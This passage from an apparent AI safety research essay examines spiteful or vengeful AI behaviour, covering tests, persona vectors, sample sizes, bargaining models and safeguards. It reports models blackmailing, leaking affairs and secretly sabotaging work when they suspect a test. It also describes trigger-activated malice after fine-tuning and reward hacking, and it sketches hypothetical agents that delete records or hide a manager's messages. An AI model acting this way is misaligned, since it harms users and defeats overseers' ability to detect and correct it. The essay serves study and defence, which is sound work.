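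The study gives some idea of how much harm to expect from slips. In one experiment, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted a choice into the transcript as if the model had made it, then let the model act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful choice and about 3% of the time after a refusal. Some of the harmful actions after a refusal may be errors, and in others the model may have gone back to the choice it would have made itself. A harm rate of 3% in a scenario where the model gains nothing from harm would therefore be poor evidence of spite.

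The harm rate also depended heavily on how a conflict was presented. In 94 of the conflicts, the rate was 48% when the model described its next action in a sentence and 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. The researchers then moved these conflicts into a simulated mailbox. The rate was 45% when the prompt stated both the facts and the harmful option, 25% when the model had to work out what to do, and 3% when it also had to find the facts.

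That last figure looks like good behaviour, but most of it isn't refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager split the harm rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decision}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decision}).$$

In the hardest version, 84% of runs ended without the model either doing the harm or refusing it. Of the remaining runs, roughly one in six was harmful. Matched scenarios therefore have to be equally easy to understand and finish. If deleting the shutdown email also makes the model less likely to notice the affair, leaks will become rarer for a reason unrelated to motive.

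### Paying to hurt another player

Economists have a direct test for spite, the *money-burning game*, in which people can pay to destroy someone else's earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 40 pence of their own money to cut other people's bonuses. The researchers told them that nobody would gain financially. Participants mainly targeted people who had earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answers, so the game measured resentment of perceived cheats more than general spite. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* describes a purer test of spite, which gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous strangers at no cost and without anyone being able to tell.

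The nearest results for language models come from games in which the target has done something wrong. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, let models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate. Each game lasted a single round, so punishment couldn't improve the player's later behaviour. The number of punishments in 100 trials varied enormously:

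| Model | When the model was the victim | When someone else was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |

GPT-4o punished far more often on behalf of a stranger than on its own behalf, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a grudge. Paying to punish with no future benefit looks like vengeance by the definitions used here, but this pattern looks more like applying a rule about fairness.

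*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults and found a similar pattern. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer who held 10 points could reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up between zero and nine points. People punished more when the split was more unfair and less when punishing required more points. The models punished more than people did, and the number of points required affected their decisions less. Their punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high.

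An observer who gives up nine points to destroy 16 of the divider's acts as though $\alpha$, the weight the spite formula gives to the other player's loss, is above $9/16$, or about 0.56. Dislike of inequality, which Cook and colleagues found in most models, doesn't explain the choice well, because cutting the divider from 16 points to zero widens the gap between the players from two points to 14.

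Even so, this is weak evidence of spite. Points are worth nothing to a language model unless the prompt makes them matter, so giving up nine may be no sacrifice. The researchers also gave each agent a persona and asked it to report its emotions before it decided. A second experiment showed that the question about emotions itself increased punishment.

A better test for models would make the target innocent and no richer than the model. It would have two versions, only one of which would reward the model for destroying the target's points. It could also borrow a useful feature from Ramamoorthy and colleagues' point-allocation game, in which each model first chose without being told whether it was ahead or behind. Researchers would have to test many models separately, because Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a 48-fold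 difference in cooperation among 25 models.

### Responding to provocation

Psychologists often study aggression by provoking people and watching how they respond. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to test eight models released by mid-2026. A user asked for harmless help, such as fixing code, and over five messages became frustrated, insulting and finally abusive. Each model went through 48 of these conversations.

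By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended 24 of the abusive conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol 15, Qwen3 Max 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 10. The other four models never ended one. Claude Opus 4.8 always said it was still available but did any work on the task in only eight of its 48 final replies, while Grok 4.5 kept working in 44. A smaller comparison involved users who stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. On the two tasks common to both groups, models ended 11 of 96 abusive conversations and only one of 64 frustrated ones.

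Insults therefore seem to affect what some models do, but leaving isn't retaliation. Guey and colleagues didn't record whether an assistant insulted the user back, and the assistants couldn't have done anything worse. To test for retaliation, researchers could give an agent access to the user's files and see whether it deletes any after the user insults it. They would need a matched version with a polite user, and another in which someone other than the files' owner insults the agent.

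The prompt for such a test should not describe the agent's temperament. In *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), researchers told models to play children with different kinds of aggression, and the hot-tempered ones showed anger and retaliated. Across 1,920 simulated interactions, provocation produced more aggression than neutral scenes did. This shows that models can simulate how an aggressive child reacts, but it is very weak evidence of how an assistant would react when it isn't playing a role.

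### Persona vectors

All of these tests wait for a model to do something. *Persona vectors*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, look for signs of a character trait in the model's internal activity. Researchers extract one much as they extract an emotion vector:

1. They describe the trait in words and write pairs of opposite instructions, such as one for a cruel character and one for a kind character.
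2. The model answers the same questions under both instructions.
3. They average its activations under each instruction and subtract one average from the other, $v = \bar{a}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{a}_{\text{good}}$.
4. They repeat this at each layer of the model and keep the vector that changes behaviour most when they add it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses. Developers can steer with the vector, for example by subtracting it to suppress a trait that appeared after fine-tuning. They can also monitor a model by measuring how far its current activity $a$ points along the vector,

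$$m = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

When $m$ rises, the model's answers are likely to show more of the trait, so a rise could alert a developer to a change in character before anyone sees a harmful act.

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that scores how evil an answer is, but "evil" in these instructions covers several motives. They mention malice and satisfaction from human pain, but also the use of "deception and cruelty as tools". An AI that blackmails someone to stay switched on could score highly, and so could one that enjoys frightening people.

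The vector may also respond to fiction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used five pairs of descriptions and 20 questions to extract its evil vector. One description presents Alex, a man who finds "deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates", and its counterpart presents a character with a strong ethical compass. A vector that separates these two characters might well become active when a novelist asks for help with a villain.

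Researchers could use the matched design here too, contrasting stories in which someone hurts a victim for money with stories in which they inflict the same injury for nothing. Subtracting the averages should remove most of what the stories share, including the injury, and leave something closer to the difference in motive. Researchers would still need to check that steering with the result affects behaviour. They would also need to steer gently, because in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), very strong steering toward a sense of threat made a model repetitive and incoherent.

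### When the model plays along or suspects a test

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, whose crimes on stage are no evidence of how he behaves at home. But a model that copies a role can still do real damage, so before researchers dismiss a result as acting, they should vary the character and make the setting more ordinary to measure how much the harm depends on the role.

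A model may also recognise the test, which could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave well to pass it, or behave badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 12 of 20 runs of one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the suspicion mattered.

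Matching the scenarios helps only if both look equally artificial. A model trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, could behave unusually well in the version with a payoff and less well in the one without, which would make the payoff look less important than it is.

Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. Their rates show that a behaviour can recur, but they don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

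### How many runs are enough

The small samples in most of these studies can establish common behaviour but can't rule out rare behaviour. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the rate:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Observing no harm in 300 runs puts an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate. Each zero in the blackmail results comes from only 25 runs, and Lasnier and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 13.3%.

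Even 1% is far too high a limit for a popular product. If one use in 100,000 caused harm, a system used a million times a day would produce ten cases daily. A test of 300 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. A developer would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Those runs also have to cover different scenarios, because a developer would learn much more from 300 scenarios than from 300 repeats of one. Lasnier and colleagues sampled a single prompt 25 times for each version, so their limit applies only to that prompt, not to every mailbox that contains a secret.

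At this scale, an AI judge usually has to read the transcripts, and its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In 300,000 runs, it would raise about 300 false alarms alongside roughly three real cases. People could read all 303 flagged transcripts, but a developer who reported the judge's count directly would overstate the rate about a hundredfold.

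Researchers can avoid some of this sampling by calculating the probability of a harmful choice from the scores a model gives to its possible next words, as Jaipersaud and Creager did. In principle, this can detect a one-in-100,000 chance from a single prompt. But their model still took the harmful action about 3% of the time after a refusal, so the probability of a harmful answer would be a poor predictor of actions as rare as one in 100,000.

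## How bad harm without a payoff could become

A harmful act that occurs once in 100,000 uses might be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how much damage the AI can do at once and whether it then continues. A sceptic can accept that models sometimes act harmfully for no gain and still expect such harm to be self-limiting.

### Why it might stay small

The hostile speech on record has mostly been brief. Bing's threats ended with the conversation, and xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts within a day. Hostile speech is also easy to notice because the victim usually sees it at once, whereas a flaw that an AI hides in software could go unnoticed for years. It often backfires too. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model toward strong anger, it exposed the executive's affair and so lost its leverage.

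Even a small act, such as sending one cruel message, could contribute to a suicide if the message reached someone in crisis. But a catastrophe would probably take a long series of coordinated steps, most of them hidden.

There is some evidence that AI models are bad at this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually had a model attempt each task at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

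$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model's errors can come from bias, which makes it wrong in the same way each time, or from variance, which makes its errors differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time to a question about being disconnected. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

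If they are right, a malicious impulse would usually fade before it turned into a campaign. Suppose a plot takes 50 steps, and at each step the AI has a 90% chance of sticking with it. The chance that it finishes is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

or about one in 200. But if the chance of sticking with it rises to 99% per step, the AI finishes about 61% of the time. The argument therefore depends on AI systems staying quite erratic.

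The findings of Hägele and colleagues may not hold for newer models. The leading models in their study date from 2025, and larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. The researchers also worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias, meaning consistent error, will come to dominate as models improve. A reward that favours cruelty would be one such mistake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 kept at it for days and divided up the work, so current systems can sustain a harmful project, at least when it serves their task.

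### Where that argument fails

An AI that valued suffering for its own sake would have the same reasons to plan, wait and gather power as an AI with any other lasting goal, and it would also have a reason to avoid conspicuous outbursts. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other features of an AI's behaviour, because agents generally try to protect what they want from change. Habits and copied roles lack this protection. Harm valued for itself is therefore the most dangerous of the motive classes. It also has the least evidence behind it, and nobody has found a model with a lasting wish to hurt people.

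People with the skill to release a plague rarely want to, as Amodei notes, but some people who want to kill on that scale lack only the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, couldn't make a contagious weapon. Amodei worries that AI will give people like these the missing skill. A model could also have both the skill and the desire, because it learns biology regardless of its temperament and has no career to lose. However, developers also train models to behave decently, which universities don't do for their biologists.

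Harm can also grow without any plan if many copies of a model share a flaw. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, which would then fail in similar ways. If a million copies each have a one-in-100,000 chance of an outburst on any given day, and the outbursts are independent, there will be about ten a day. If instead they all depend on one shared trigger that occurs on one day in 100,000, the long-run average is still ten a day, but all million outbursts happen on the same day, about once every 270 years on average. A company that can easily deal with ten incidents a day might not survive a million at once.

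Having copies of a model check each other's work helps only if the copies fail independently. In an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance but left bias unchanged. Amodei similarly doubts that good AIs would keep bad ones in check, because the whole industry uses much the same training techniques.

A flaw can also spread after deployment. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image could corrupt a simulated network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. If the number of corrupted agents doubled at each step, this would take about 20 steps. The attack bypassed the models' safety training and didn't make them spiteful, but a hostile persona might spread similarly.

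The last exception needs only one copy and one moment of aggression. The damage depends on what the AI has permission to do, just as an angry person can do more damage at the controls of a train than in an empty room. Companies have already built tools that use language models for military planning, according to Hammond and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 study in which five models ran simulated countries and all of them escalated conflicts to some degree, even when peaceful options were available. The study shows why we shouldn't count on a model's restraint in such a job, though it isn't evidence of spite. Erratic aggression would still be dangerous, because the model's other actions can't make up for irreversible damage.

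### How spite makes agreement harder

Spite could also do damage by turning disputes into fights. The standard way to study this comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two people who can split $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even chances of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives them more than that. Because fighting leaves the two sides with less in total, there is normally some deal that both prefer. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Spiteful agents are another exception, because they may want the other side to lose even if they don't enjoy the fight.

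Suppose agents A and B, which work for different companies, have to divide time on a shared computer, and the time is worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability $p$, B wins all of it with probability $1-p$, and each loses $c$ by fighting. Each agent's utility is its own gain minus $\alpha$ times the other's.

1. If they agree that A gets a share $x$, B gets $1-x$. A's utility is $x - \alpha(1-x)$, which equals $(1+\alpha)x - \alpha$.
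2. If they fight, A expects to end up with $p - c$ and B with $1 - p - c$. A's utility is $(p-c) - \alpha(1-p-c)$, which equals $(1+\alpha)p - \alpha - (1-\alpha)c$.
3. A prefers the agreement if the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

$$x > p - c\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

4. The same steps for B show that it prefers the agreement if

$$x < p + c\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

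5. The range of divisions that both prefer to fighting is the gap between these limits:

$$\text{width} = \frac{2c(1-\alpha)}{1+\alpha}.$$

With even chances and $c = 0.1$, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Macé and colleagues give two reasons why the range shrinks. A spiteful agent minds the cost of fighting less because fighting also hurts the other side, so the formula multiplies $c$ by $1-\alpha$. The agent also gets more out of winning because whatever it wins, the other side loses, so the formula divides by $1+\alpha$.

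When $\alpha$ is above 1, each agent cares more about the other's losses than about its own, which would be extreme spite. No division then suits both agents, however destructive the fight would be. Higher costs make fighting more attractive to them, so the prospect of mutual ruin would no longer deter either side.

The derivation assumes that the two agents have the same $\alpha$ and the same costs, agree on the odds, are indifferent to risk, can divide the prize in any proportion and will keep to a deal. Changing these assumptions can change the result a lot. As Fearon notes, agents that dislike risk have more room to agree. If only A is spiteful, the range of acceptable deals has width $2c/(1+\alpha)$, which never reaches zero. At $\alpha = 1$ the width is 0.10, and A gets at least half the prize in every deal that remains. People who are not spiteful could therefore still make peace with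 a spiteful AI, though on worse terms.

A narrow range leaves less room for mistakes, though the two sides won't fight if both can find it. Suppose each agent believes it has a 55% chance of winning. Without spite, each will accept any share above 0.45, so they can still split the prize evenly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each insists on about 0.52, so no split satisfies both and they fight. Neither spite nor overconfidence alone would have caused the fight.

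Agents can also make mistakes without being overconfident. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent unsure of what the other side will accept has to weigh the benefit of a better deal against the risk of refusal. They don't expect smarter AI to remove this problem by default, because each side still has reasons to keep information private.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that competition produces agents like these. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2016) models small groups, such as neighbouring countries, and finds that the preferences that survive evolution lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that purely self-interested players would accept.

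We don't know $\alpha$ for any real AI system, and it is hard to infer from behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) explains why this is hard for kindness, since a model that cooperates may care about the other player or may just expect something in return. It suggests changing who the other player is while keeping the practical stakes the same. If the model's behaviour changes, that is evidence it cares about the other player's interests. The same test should work for spite.

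### Deliberate suffering and extinction

Some writers think an AI could cause something worse than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that *suffering risks*, in which severe suffering occurs on an astronomical scale whether or not anyone wants it, are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls some cases "incidental", such as a civilisation that exploits vast numbers of artificial minds for their labour. Only deliberate suffering can be harm without a payoff, and the guide's "agential" cases include AIs that create it.

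The argument for ranking deliberate suffering as worse than extinction is that extinction destroys everything good about the future but also ends suffering. Unlike an indifferent AI, one that wants its victims to suffer has a reason to keep them alive and would look for ways to make their suffering worse. Many people would prefer death to endless torture, so the ranking doesn't require an unusual moral theory.

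It matters for setting priorities only if such an outcome is likely enough. Let $p_S$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of deliberate mass suffering and of extinction, and let $S$ and $E$ measure how bad they are. By expected value, the suffering deserves at least as much concern when

$$\frac{p_S}{p_E} \ge \frac{E}{S}.$$

If it would be 1,000 times as bad as extinction, it needs to be only a thousandth as likely.

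The usual reply is that the probability of such an outcome is too low, or too uncertain, to guide anyone's work. An AI would have to want suffering more than almost anything else, and gain and keep overwhelming power. Keeping people alive to hurt them is also a much more specific goal than using their atoms for something else. No one knows the ratio of $S$ to $E$, and anyone who picks a large enough number can make any remote possibility look urgent. Sotala and Gloor's claim about probability doesn't resolve this objection, since it also covers incidental suffering.

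Macé and colleagues give one reason not to put the probability at zero, which is that several belief systems have endorsed eternal torment for sinners, so models can learn the idea of unlimited punishment from human culture. But people with these beliefs seldom try to inflict such torment themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a different argument, that very few people work on these risks and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than fully solving alignment. If so, a little extra work could be very valuable even if the probability is low, but this isn't evidence that the probability is higher.

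The reply seems right for most threat models. A company that sells an office assistant does not need a scenario about astronomical suffering. The reply is less convincing as a reason to refuse easy precautions against lasting malice, since those precautions would also prevent smaller harms.

### Recording how severe a harm could be

A threat model can describe severity with four questions:

- **Persistence:** how long would the AI keep trying to do harm, and would it start again in a new session?
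- **Planning:** would it prepare, hide what it is doing or look for more access?
- **Reach:** how many people could it affect with its present permissions, and how many copies share the flaw?
- **Reversibility:** could anyone undo the damage, and would they notice in time?

An analyst can answer these questions even when the AI's motive class is "unknown". Here are the answers for two invented cases. In one, an agent that maintains a hospital's computers deletes patient records after a technician insults it. In the other, an office assistant holds a grudge against a manager who once overruled it.

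| | Brief outburst at the hospital | Lasting grudge in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Minutes | Months, because it saves notes about her that later sessions read |
| Planning | None | It hides her messages only when the loss will look like an accident |
| Reach | Every patient, and other hospitals if their agents share the flaw | One manager, for now |
| Reversibility | Poor if the agent can also delete the backups | Partial, since she can recover the messages but perhaps not a lost promotion |

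Adding these answers up into one score would hide how much the harm depends on the AI's access. The outburst involves no planning and is over in minutes, but it is the worse of the two because of what the hospital's agent can delete. The grudge does less damage today but would get much worse if the company gave the assistant more access, since the assistant would look for ways to use that access against her. An analyst should therefore answer the questions twice, once for the AI's current permissions and once for its planned ones.

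## Choosing safeguards for each source of harm

A company can usually discourage harm that serves a goal by removing the gain, threatening a penalty or offering a better deal. These methods only work on an AI that weighs what it would gain or lose. For example, if no single manager can cancel an AI's shutdown, the AI has no reason to blackmail a manager to stop it, but it could still leak the manager's affair with nothing to gain.

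A penalty might deter an AI that values harm for its own sake. Under the spite formula, such an AI hurts someone when $\alpha h > c$, so the company would have to raise the cost $c$ above $\alpha h$ without knowing $\alpha$. A model that is copying a role or repeating a habit may not weigh consequences at all. In Anthropic's steering experiment, Claude lost its own leverage when steered strongly toward anger. Threats could also backfire, since many models in the blackmail tests misbehaved after learning that they faced replacement. Bargaining has similar problems, because spite narrows the range of deals an AI will accept, and a habit serves no goal that a deal could satisfy.

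Limits on access work whatever the motive. Expected harm is roughly

$$r \times n \times D,$$

where $r$ is the chance that one use leads to harm, $n$ is the number of uses and $D$ is the average damage. A developer can rarely run enough tests to show that $r$ is tiny, but a company controls much of $D$ when it grants permissions. If the agent that maintains a hospital's computers can't touch the backups, the hospital can restore most of what it deletes. Releasing an update to a few customers first limits how many copies can fail together. These limits have a cost, since an assistant that needs approval for every email saves nobody much time. It makes sense to require approval mainly for actions that are hard to undo.

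Oversight should be just as general. A monitor that checks only for plans to gain power will miss an outburst, so it should also check for effects, such as private information leaving the company. Anthropic suggests tracking emotion vectors for states like desperation, because one signal covers many more situations than a list of specific bad behaviours. Persona vectors could serve the same purpose. A person would need to interpret either signal, because the "angry" vector can also become active when a model recognises a harmful request.

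### Competition

Macé and colleagues recommend scoring AIs on absolute performance instead of on whether they beat a rival, and rewarding them for benefiting others. The building contest shows how these remedies combine. Building earned the AI 2 points and its rival 3, while sabotage earned them 1 and 0. Suppose the trainers add a bonus $w$ for winning and a reward of $\beta$ for each point the rival earns. Building is then worth $2 + 3\beta$ and sabotage $1 + w$, so the AI learns to build if

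$$w < 1 + 3\beta.$$

If the model gets no reward for the rival's points, any bonus above 1 trains the model to sabotage the rival. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ raises that threshold to 2.5. Dropping the bonus is simpler if the trainers can do it.

Rewarding AIs for helping each other could make them more loyal to each other, which isn't always good for people. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face risked failing their own tasks to help the others. The reward should account for everyone the AI's actions affect.

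Macé and colleagues would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where the games serve safety, as in debate training. Removing the games may do less than they hope, because spite and a wish to win lead to the same behavior in a zero-sum game. The replacements should include tasks in which the AI loses points for hurting another player, which would actively train against spite.

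Companies can also avoid telling deployed agents that they are in a contest. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, models hardly seemed competitive unless they were explicitly prompted to compete.

No one has measured how these remedies affect spite. The closest evidence on rewarding benefit to others comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without these rewards. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour on other subjects. But these were conversations with users, and the model had no rival to sabotage.

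### Would a less spiteful AI get worse deals?

Macé and colleagues raise the objection to their own proposal that rivals may offer worse terms to an AI they believe is less spiteful. In the game where two AIs share ten points, the proposer offered four points to an AI it recognised as spiteful ($\alpha = 0.5$) and one point to a selfish AI. Suppose a proposer recognises spite with probability $q$ and otherwise offers one point, which the spiteful AI rejects. The spiteful AI then averages $4q$ points and the selfish one averages 1, so the spiteful AI earns more on average only if $q$ is above 25%.

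Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small because rivals may not know what shaped an AI's preferences, or may have committed to a strategy before anyone changed those preferences. They also think reducing spite matters most if alignment has failed, in which case people have less reason to want the AI to bargain well.

The first reason looks weaker for a popular model, because a rival could bargain with it thousands of times and learn what it accepts. The last reason would do little to reassure a customer whose assistant is negotiating a lease. Researchers could measure the effect by training one copy of a model against spite, letting other agents bargain repeatedly with both copies, and comparing the offers each copy receives. An AI could also get the better offers without spite by following a known rule of rejecting anything below four points.

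Such a rule is a mild form of punishment, and Macé and colleagues do want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. They would rule out punishment that an AI carries out because it wants to hurt the offender. The difficulty is telling the two apart. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 extra points, and each later round of mutual defection costs that player 2. If the other side notices a defection with probability $d$, then $k$ rounds of punishment deter it when

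$$k > \frac{1}{d}.$$

If the other side notices every defection, two rounds are enough for deterrence. If it notices one in ten, deterrence takes 11 rounds, and an observer who doesn't know $d$, the share of defections noticed, could easily mistake this for vengeance. Researchers could vary $d$ to see whether the AI's punishments change with it. A developer who can't tell deterrence from vengeance could still limit the form of punishment, for instance by letting an agent refuse to deal with a cheat but not damage the cheat's files.

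### Imitation

For aggression copied from human writing, developers can change a model's training data or train the character it plays. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs worked very well for Tice and colleagues, and it lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the model's initial training gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to start from scratch. Filtering out other writing about AI as well added little benefit.

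The effect may not last in stronger models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents. After reasoning training, the model did no better on realistic agent tasks than one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs or one trained on neither set. In ordinary conversations, both sets tended to improve behaviour, perhaps because they made the subject of alignment more prominent.

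Kutasov and colleagues got more durable results with documents about Claude's principles, but their later training targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents about a model's intended character substantially reduced agents' misconduct when alignment training followed. Good documents may therefore work better as preparation for character training than as a substitute for it.

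Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of training the character directly. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime:

| Extra training | Average misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss values and ethics | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
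| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set. Its quality mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles.

Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour on a broader audit, so developers should keep some tests out of training.

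In all three scenarios the AI has something to gain, so the results don't show that such training prevents cruelty. About 12,000 of Anthropic's fictional stories are more relevant to anger, because they show characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying composed in difficult conversations. Adding stories like these reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological content was responsible, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

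### Does calm training only hide anger?

Developers could also train a model directly to sound calm. Anthropic warns that this might leave the underlying state in place and teach the model to conceal it. A concealed state would be harder to monitor and could still affect what the model does.

Google's Gemma 3 27B often sounded distressed after users repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles to train it to prefer the calm reply in each pair. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, even on other subjects, and the model's scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning did not drop.

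The training seems to have changed more than the model's wording, because signs of negative emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the model processed very frustrated text. Training only the later layers, which are closer to the output, didn't work.

This is encouraging, but when the researchers started a reply in the middle of a breakdown, the treated model stayed highly frustrated in 38% of its continuations. Gemma stood out more for frustration and self-criticism than for anger, so the results may not apply to hostility toward a user. Soligo and colleagues think a more capable model might learn to hide such a state. They are especially wary of training a model's written reasoning to look calm, which could remove a useful warning sign.

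Ordinary post-training can also reduce internal signs of spite. The full emotion study on the Transformer Circuits Thread found that post-training made Sonnet 4.5's "spiteful" vector less active just before the model answered. Developers who train for calm should take the same kind of measurement before and after training, and check the model's behaviour as well as its tone.

### Narrow faults

Screening fine-tuning data is the obvious way to prevent emergent misalignment, but the filter has to be very good. If half of a dataset is bad and a filter catches 90% of the bad examples, about 9% of what remains is bad. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on data that was only 5% insecure code gave malicious answers when the question resembled the training data.

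They also tested several ways to reduce the damage from bad data, and each made the model look much safer than it was:

| Safeguard | Model | Malicious answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Retrain on 10,000 good chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users ask for the insecure code, for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

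The cue could be harmless in itself. For the first two rows it was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, and for the third it was a note that the request was for a class. Retraining left the least malice. The earlier experiment, in which 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of a model's malice, may still have missed a small amount that appears only with a cue.

When the fault is reward hacking, developers can use *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions during training so that cheating doesn't imply a bad character. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes training prompts that explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. The example is then no longer evidence of malice, as with insecure code written for a class. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour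 before training protected better against it after training.

Inoculation worked for Jose and Stastny, whose model learned to cheat but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never cheated. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time during training but almost never cheated after the researchers removed the added instruction. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

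The instruction probably has to be present during the training itself, since Jose and Stastny's documents with the same message made the misalignment worse. But another set of their documents linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning. Documents may create new associations more easily than they break old ones.

Inoculation can also leave a model with a trigger for malicious behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It later gave malicious answers when told only to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI". It did so especially often when told not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, an instruction much like one that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. This shows how a model could pass its tests and then turn hostile after an operator adds one careless sentence, though it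 doesn't show that Grok had been through similar training.

The problem may be smaller in practice, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When the training instruction was repeated later, the model gave malicious answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. Developers should still test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble the training instruction, including ones that say the opposite.

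Training for good character might give some protection before a fault occurs. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted the broader effects of training on bad medical advice much better than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the beneficial traits may not account for the whole difference.

### A worked entry

Here is an entry for a hypothetical office assistant that might imitate human anger. The main safeguard is a limit on the assistant's ability to send email, because the company doesn't know how often the assistant would behave this way.

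| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The model learned from human writing how angry people behave, and post-training did not fully stop it from acting that way. |
| Route | A manager insults the assistant and overrules it. The assistant finds messages about her affair and sends them to the whole company, as a furious employee might. |
| Conditions | It can read private mail and send messages without approval. A long hostile exchange or a combative personality file makes the leak more likely. It needs no threat of shutdown. |
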